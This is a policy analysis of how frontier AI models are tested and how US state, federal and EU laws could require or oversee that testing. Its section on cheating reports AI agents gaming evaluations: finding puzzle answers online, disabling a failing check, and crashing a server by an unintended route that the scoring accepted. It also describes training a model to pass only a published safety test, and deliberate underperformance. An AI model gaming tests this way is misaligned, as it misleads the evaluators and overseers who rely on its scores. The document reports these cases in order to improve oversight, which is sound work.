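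For red-teaming, NIST recommends experts who are independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or money than an attacker, the developer should make the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access.

The draft also says developers should describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it," including the prompts and settings, and record each red team's members, time and level of access. Under the draft, a company that gave its model ten puzzles with one attempt at each would have to record those details.

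NIST's advice on how hard to test is too vague to serve as a legal standard. It sets no minimum number of attempts or tokens, many recommendations begin with "consider," and developers may meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate." Two companies could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed it. The record-keeping advice is more precise, because an inspector can check whether a company saved its prompts. NIST also suggests that developers who use a different method explain why it works at least as well. A legislature could make that explanation mandatory without requiring any particular test.

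Comments on AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still lists the second draft, but NIST last updated that page in January 2025.

The Center's second draft, AI 800-2, deals with benchmarks that computers can run and score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center released it on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analyzing and reporting the results. It too is voluntary and apparently still a draft, but other evaluators already refer to it. In July, an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), referred readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing AI agents, which the network's own guide to best practices left out.

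A third document, AI 800-3, is about the uncertainty in benchmark scores. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST showed that its statistical method often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A law could require an error range with every score, which would help readers notice when a test used too few questions or attempts.

### Catching models that cheat

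In late 2025, the Center built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its own past evaluations for cheating, and staff checked every successful case that it found. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes several:

- On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found answers or walkthroughs on the internet three times, and the older model o3 did so once.
- On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks without properly fixing the problem. In one, it simply disabled the check that was failing.
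- On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success.

Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, so it probably changed the Center's overall scores very little. Failed attempts were much more common. The Center searched the Cybench transcripts of 14 models for guessing and found that all 14 had tried to guess an answer at least once, but none had succeeded. NIST warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

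The Center then changed its methods, deciding to run coding tests offline and to limit hacking tests to approved websites and software downloads, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote unclear instructions, since some models had broken rules that nobody had told them about. It later contributed these lessons to a paper with Britain's AI Security Institute and other evaluators, according to NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

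Transcripts can also explain a low score, for example by showing that a tool broke or that the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least a representative sample, which lets them keep the remaining tasks private. The Center itself learned only from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

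Most of this advice would be hard to put into law, because the right fix depends on the benchmark. But a duty to keep all transcripts for a set number of years and show them to an inspector would be precise and fairly cheap.

### What STREAM asks companies to report

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society groups. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories, and some apply only to certain tests:

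| Category | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test addresses, the scores that would indicate or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the company wrote and checked the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability |
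| Performance | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts scored and how the company recruited them, or another comparison with an explanation |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

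If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from the third party.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For its best-reported test, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on one test and eight of 22 on another.

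At least one company fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and no company met the other seven even partly. None gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full or stated what result would have changed its conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies could not have followed it, and the scores may not reflect how they report on newer models.

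The missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on virology questions with one correct choice each, and both scored 59%. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later used a harder format in which a model had to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's easier format had probably hidden o3's improvement over o1. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI's choice of format is not evidence of bad faith.

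Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

STREAM measures how well a company reports a test rather than how good the test is. A company could earn full marks by describing a poor test honestly, and it loses none for subjects it never tested. An honest description would still let outsiders see that the test was poor, but they would also need some way to check that the description was true.

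### Repeating the test

The most direct way to check a company's score is for someone else to run the test, as the Center did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For an unreleased model, the outside tester needs the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

A repeat test is also of little use to the public if the company can hide the result. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could take tests designed with the Center and choose whether to share their results with it. This made testing more attractive to companies, but it also let them keep bad scores private.

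Even an independent tester may not be able to predict how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that the problem gets worse when evaluators test systems of several agents instead of a single model.

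### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12, 2026, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see things that a published report would rarely reveal, such as which planned tests the staff dropped or whether they chose a token budget after looking at the results.

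Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

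In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, and on October 15 it announced better terms for METR (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. METR's arrangement with OpenAI in June was much weaker because OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on private information.

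Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest, and evaluators in the lower tiers have weaker rights. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and its work includes checking whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' intentions. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm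 something.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that they get less access than Altman promised. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources needed for a particular assessment, which is narrower than an employee's general access.

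Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

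These agreements give evaluators more insight into companies than any federal law now does. But each company chooses its evaluators, and no known law would stop it from ending its agreement.

### Does it matter who picks and pays the checker?

The best evidence comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomized trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Factories there had to have their pollution audited every year, but they chose and paid their own auditors.

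The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. Because the new system combined several changes, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

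AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest when the developer that hires them can decline to hire them again. Their reputations may matter more to them than a local auditor's did, and METR and Apollo are nonprofits with a public safety mission. Still, the trial is a good reason to doubt that professional pride will be enough, especially if companies can shop around for auditors under the Accord or state laws.

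Random rechecks would be easy to copy for automated AI tests. If a company reports 20 tests and has misreported three of them, an inspector who repeats four at random has about a 51% chance of catching at least one:

1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17) ≈ 0.51

A company that expected to face those odds with every new model would be taking a serious risk. Rechecking works less well for human trials because they can take weeks to repeat.

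Companies may fall short of security requirements when nobody outside checks their work, as some American defense contractors did. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. The Pentagon made contractors responsible for meeting them by the end of 2017 but mostly relied on the companies' own word. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The Pentagon later told contractors to report a score, which can range from −203 to 110.

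One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. This is an extreme example, and it doesn't show how often contractors gave themselves inflated scores.

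NIST's list was specific, so the government could show that the score was wrong. It would be much harder to prove that an AI company had falsely claimed to follow AI 800-1, which lets each developer decide what is appropriate.

The Pentagon began phasing in a certification program in November 2025, with outside assessments for many contractors due to start a year later. Those assessments address the problem of contractors grading themselves, but contractors generally choose and pay their assessors, which is the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed.

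### Federally funded assessors

Mingyan Liu proposes a way to avoid that conflict in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch mistakes.

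She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These research organizations, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. They already have secure facilities and staff with cybersecurity experience. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models.

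The proposal would remove the developers' financial influence, though it would add time and cost. But the assessors would depend on the Defense Department, which has its own interests in AI and has been in open conflict with Anthropic. The process would also be voluntary and cover only hacking ability. To expose weak company tests more generally, Congress would have to give such assessors a right to see the companies' records and extend their work to other dangers.

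### Fixed tests or standards for good testing?

A law could instead name the tests that every company must run. The usual objection is that fixed tests go out of date and that companies learn to pass them. The Center's experience with Cybench supports this objection, because two models found answers to its puzzles online. McCaslin and colleagues also cite research showing that companies have tried several versions of a model to get a high score on particular benchmarks.

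They also draw a warning from Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Its software turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected the standard laboratory test. Engineers exposed the difference by testing cars on the road. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to refuse the exact requests in a published safety test.

Supporters of testing rules can reply that a rule doesn't have to fix the tasks. It could set standards for quality, access and record-keeping, and require a company to:

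- test the version it plans to release, or explain what has changed since the test
- report scores at several token budgets
- state the number of attempts and give an error range for every score
- keep all transcripts, including those from runs it decided not to report
- let an assessor it did not choose repeat a random sample of the tests

These requirements would not go out of date as quickly as a list of puzzles. NIST is already moving in this direction outside the Center. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces its draft four-stage method for building assessments around an organization's needs instead of giving everyone the same test.

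If tasks are left open, companies could meet all these requirements and still choose questions that have little to do with the danger. An assessor would therefore need the authority to reject a test as irrelevant, but judging relevance takes expertise and invites disputes. Companies that run different tests are also hard to compare.

The objection to fixed tests applies strongly to a published list of questions but much less to fixed procedures. A sensible rule would set the procedures and leave most tasks to the companies, with a few private government tests for comparison. The government would have to run those tests itself and replace them regularly.

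## Who chooses the tests in the laws and bills that require them?

Companies choose their own tests under the state laws on frontier models. They also mostly do so under the European Union's AI Act, although the European Commission can run tests itself. Several federal bills would give more of the choice to licensed private verifiers or government agencies, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

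| Law or proposal | Must the company test? | Who picks the tests? | Who runs them? | Who sees the results? | What follows from a bad result or a poor test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | It must assess catastrophic risks | The company | The company and any outsiders it hires | The public, in summary | Nothing automatic, but fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law or the company's own framework |
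| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | The company | Much as in California | The public, in summary | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much as in California | The company | The company, with a yearly outside audit | The public, in summary, and the auditor | The audit may expose a violation |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, for the riskiest general models | The company, or the Commission for its own tests | The company, outside evaluators or the Commission | The EU's AI Office | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
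| AI Security and Innovation Act (bill) | No | The Center, for its voluntary tests | The Center | The Center and the company | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, from the Great American AI Act draft) | It must assess catastrophic risks | The company, then a licensed verifier | The company and the verifier | The Commerce Department, and the public with redactions | Recommended fixes, fines for breaking the rules and, in an emergency, a ban |
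| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | It must take part in federal testing | The Department of Energy | The department and outside assessors | The department and the company | Fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | It must open its models to the NSA | The NSA | The NSA | The NSA, which sends the company recommendations | Release generally depends on carrying out the recommendations |
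| Senator Cantwell's framework (no bill text) | Its models must undergo testing | Testers working to NIST standards | The government and outside groups | Undecided, though companies must publish risks | Undecided |

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and, when they release a new model, publish a summary of their risk assessments.

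The law does not specify any test or level of effort. A company that runs only the ten-puzzle hacking test from the earlier example could comply if its framework requires no more than that. It might not need to run even that test if it could argue that the new model is no more capable than one it had already tested.

A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. The company can also change its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can enforce that ban. But the maximum fine for a violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to.

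The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required companies to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of this with text close to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the New York law.

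Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual outside audit starting in 2028. An audit of whether a company follows its framework could show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but probably would not show that a test was too easy.

No known provision of the three laws sends test results to NIST or any other federal body. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate "national standards," which could include NIST's work, but it lets them choose the standards. California can also let a company satisfy the state's incident-reporting rule by meeting an equivalent federal one, but that provision does not cover evaluation results.

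### Europe's stronger testing duty

The EU AI Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, including American ones. It probably imposes the strongest testing duty that leading American developers now face. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, and must document its red-teaming.

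The Act does not list the tests. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply. The code requires evaluations for four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. The ten-puzzle test would probably fall short of that standard.

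Under the code, a company normally needs independent outside evaluators too. It can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

The company sends its report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report includes at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would help officials understand a test, but officials would often miss an occasional fault. If 5% of the runs were faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty run would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

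Companies do not have to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can argue that a different method is good enough.

The Commission has been able to check such arguments since its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a company that refuses access, and it can restrict a dangerous model or take it off the European market. The Act gives NIST no role in this and does not provide for sharing results with any American agency.

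### A legal basis for the Center, without a duty to test

The federal bill that requires the least of companies has advanced the furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee unanimously advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the Center from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

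Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the Center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized funds each year.

The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the Center or rewrite its mission, but it would not require companies to test their models or hand them over. A Senate bill by Todd Young, co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell, would also give the Center a legal basis and provide for voluntary testing standards.

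### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more ambitious plan, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, and the Center would have overseen the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

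The two sponsors split the draft into 11 bills rather than introducing it as one, which would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on frontier models became the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23.

The bill would require more of larger companies. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual outside audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization.

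Under this bill, the annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company that promised to run only ten puzzles as tests, and ran them, could pass the audit, but a competent verifier should object.

The company would choose its own thresholds and tests, within minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would choose how to check them. To get a license, the verifier would have to submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate. The government could also set minimum requirements for assessments, but it would not have to write each test.

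The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, so the government could have a suspicious result checked without waiting for the next report. This is the closest the bill comes to a power to order a particular test.

A verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the report before officials saw it. The public would get a copy, which the company could redact to protect trade secrets, security and its methods of preventing harm. The Under Secretary could review any redaction that officials thought went too far.

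The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The bill does not plainly require the company to carry out every recommendation, but the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Violations such as refusing access or misrepresenting the findings could bring fines of up to $1 million each for every day they continued.

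### Would the verifiers be strict enough?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. The verifier would also have to report any limits on its access.

But the company would still choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent from the AI industry, which should exclude the worst conflicts of interest. It does not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a common fund. It also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, so the threat of losing a license would have to be the main deterrent to poor assessments.

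The standard that verifiers would apply is vague as well. A company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects $5 billion in benefits from a model and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it causes $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the company could argue that the model easily passes. A verifier who put the chance at 1 in 10 would get $10 billion in expected damage and reach the opposite conclusion. Current tests can rarely settle such a disagreement, and the standard doesn't specify how to count deaths.

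If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

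The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the improvised block on Anthropic's models in June 2026, though the government could argue that an export control rests on other grounds. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant testing methods the Secretary had published. The Center could supply those methods, but the bill would not require the Secretary to use its work.

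### Bills that would let the government run the tests

Two bills would have the government run the tests itself. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, if asked, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. Developers that did not comply could not release their models.

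The program would include classified testing and red-teaming that matches the techniques of sophisticated attackers. A company would gain little by running a weak test of its own, because officials would run a better one. The bill would require companies to take part and supply information before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass the tests. The bill instead asks the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

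In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They argued in a letter that recent hacking by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, has a narrower purpose. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review models before their first release and again after any substantial modification. It would look for serious cyber abilities and the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

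That last rule protects companies from indefinite delay, but it makes the review depend heavily on staffing. If developers submitted 20 models or major updates a year, the NSA would have an average of 1.6 reviews under way at any time if each took 30 days, or 3.3 if each took 60. The peaks would be higher because companies often release models close together. An administration that opposed the law could weaken it by assigning too few people to the reviews.

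In November, the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, according to MeriTalk. Its sponsors have little time, because the bill expires if it hasn't become law by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. It would then have to be reintroduced.

### Plans that would put NIST in charge of standards

Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point plan on October 7. Under the plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Independent auditors would check whether companies met the federal standards.

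A committee aide suggested that national security experts could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, and outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. That division makes sense because weapons tests can involve classified knowledge, and private groups such as METR already have experience with misbehaving agents. The plan would also cover open-source models.

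The framework has no legislative text, so it is unclear whether NIST would specify actual tests or only standards for good testing. Either would change NIST's position, because companies would have to meet a NIST standard even if they sold nothing to the government. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the aide said that the enforcement mechanism would be negotiated and could include civil or criminal penalties.

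Senator Mark Warner's similar proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would create a process led by NIST to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The proposal was part of a wider policy framework that he released in July.

### Should federal testing be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary system fails for the most worrying models, because the companies that make them have the most to gain from staying out. Gottheimer also argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about clearances, since a private tester without them cannot compare a model's answers with classified weapons data. But the NSA has no obvious advantage in judging, for example, whether a model manipulates its users.

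Cost is a fairly weak objection for the biggest developers. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and a testing program costing $10 million a year would add 0.3% to that. The burden could be more serious for a smaller company just above a threshold. That is a reason to increase the duties with company size, as the FRONTIER Act does.

A stronger objection is that testing delays releases. A 60-day wait can cost a company far more than the test itself, and it could also delay a useful update if the update counts as a substantial modification. The Center's assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks, so 30 days seems feasible for a well-staffed agency using automated tests. That would be too short for a human trial like the eight-week biology study, so a law with a short deadline would leave some questions unanswered at release.

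Companies also worry about exposing their secrets. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the Great American AI Act draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to ArcaMax. To address this concern, the FRONTIER Act lets companies impose reasonable security rules on verifiers. It also exempts reports sent to the Commerce Department from the Freedom of Information Act, which protects companies but means the public must rely on redacted copies.

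House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against stifling American innovation with burdensome rules. President Trump went further in September and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX." Johnson's warning has some merit, because officials could reject a good model out of caution or political hostility. But it applies much less to a bill that requires a company to run careful tests and show how it reached its results than to one that requires an agency to approve each release.

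Disclosure and outside auditing look like the easiest parts to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, told an industry conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported these ideas.

### Should federal rules replace state laws?

Congress has repeatedly failed to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue in response.

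The Great American AI Act draft included another attempt to preempt state laws. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Both the preemption clause and the new federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Supporters want one national standard because a developer normally builds one model for the whole country. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Only three states have frontier testing laws so far, and two of those laws are so similar that a company can meet much of what they require with the same framework and report.

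Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The labor federation AFL-CIO also opposed it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Some in industry, including the Business Software Alliance, supported the draft.

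The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. But the bill refers to "new substantive obligations," so a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new.

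For testing alone, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be a clear improvement on the state laws, which have nothing comparable. The timing is a problem because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The verifier duty would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed a verifier able to take on the work. If an administration never licensed one, companies could face neither state audits nor federal verification.

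Congress could fix this by letting state laws stand until the federal duties begin, or by blocking only weaker state laws. Trahan now seems to favor the second approach. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to block only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

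### Is NIST the right home for the Center?

The Great American AI Act draft would have moved the Center out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, where it would have licensed the verifiers. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, according to Transformer. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State Department could bring diplomatic experience, and the Department of War knows how the military would use the models.

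Those who favor moving AI testing out of the Commerce Department point out that the department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable model. But any other department would also have its own interests, as the Department of War's conflict with Anthropic shows. The Department of Energy may be the strongest alternative for tests involving nuclear secrets, though it has less reason to specialize in agents that hack websites or deceive their users.

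Moving the Center would also disrupt the work of a small team, and the Center might lose the trust that NIST has built with engineers in industry. The Center's biggest problems are that it lacks money and has no legal right to see a model. Moving it would not by itself solve either problem, and Congress could provide both the money and the legal right while leaving the Center where it is.

A better argument for separation is that licensing and punishment could make companies less candid with the Center. The FRONTIER Act would keep those jobs out of the Center by giving them to the new Under Secretary and the Attorney General. It would work better if it also required the Under Secretary to use the Center's expertise when approving a verifier's methods. Otherwise the new office would need to hire a second group of scarce specialists. The study that the AI Security and Innovation Act calls for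 could compare these arrangements before Congress moves any staff.

### What the new Congress has promised

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass a testing law there. Overriding a veto from Trump would take at least 11 Republican senators and, if every House member voted, about 31 House Republicans.

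Some of that support could exist. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Republicans helped write both bills for government testing. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a national standard to deal with the state laws. Cantwell, who wrote the NIST plan, is in line to replace him as chair of the committee most likely to handle it.

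More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and look into the causes of AI incidents. Democrats have also promised to investigate how companies disclose such incidents, which could reveal more about the companies' testing even if no new law passes.

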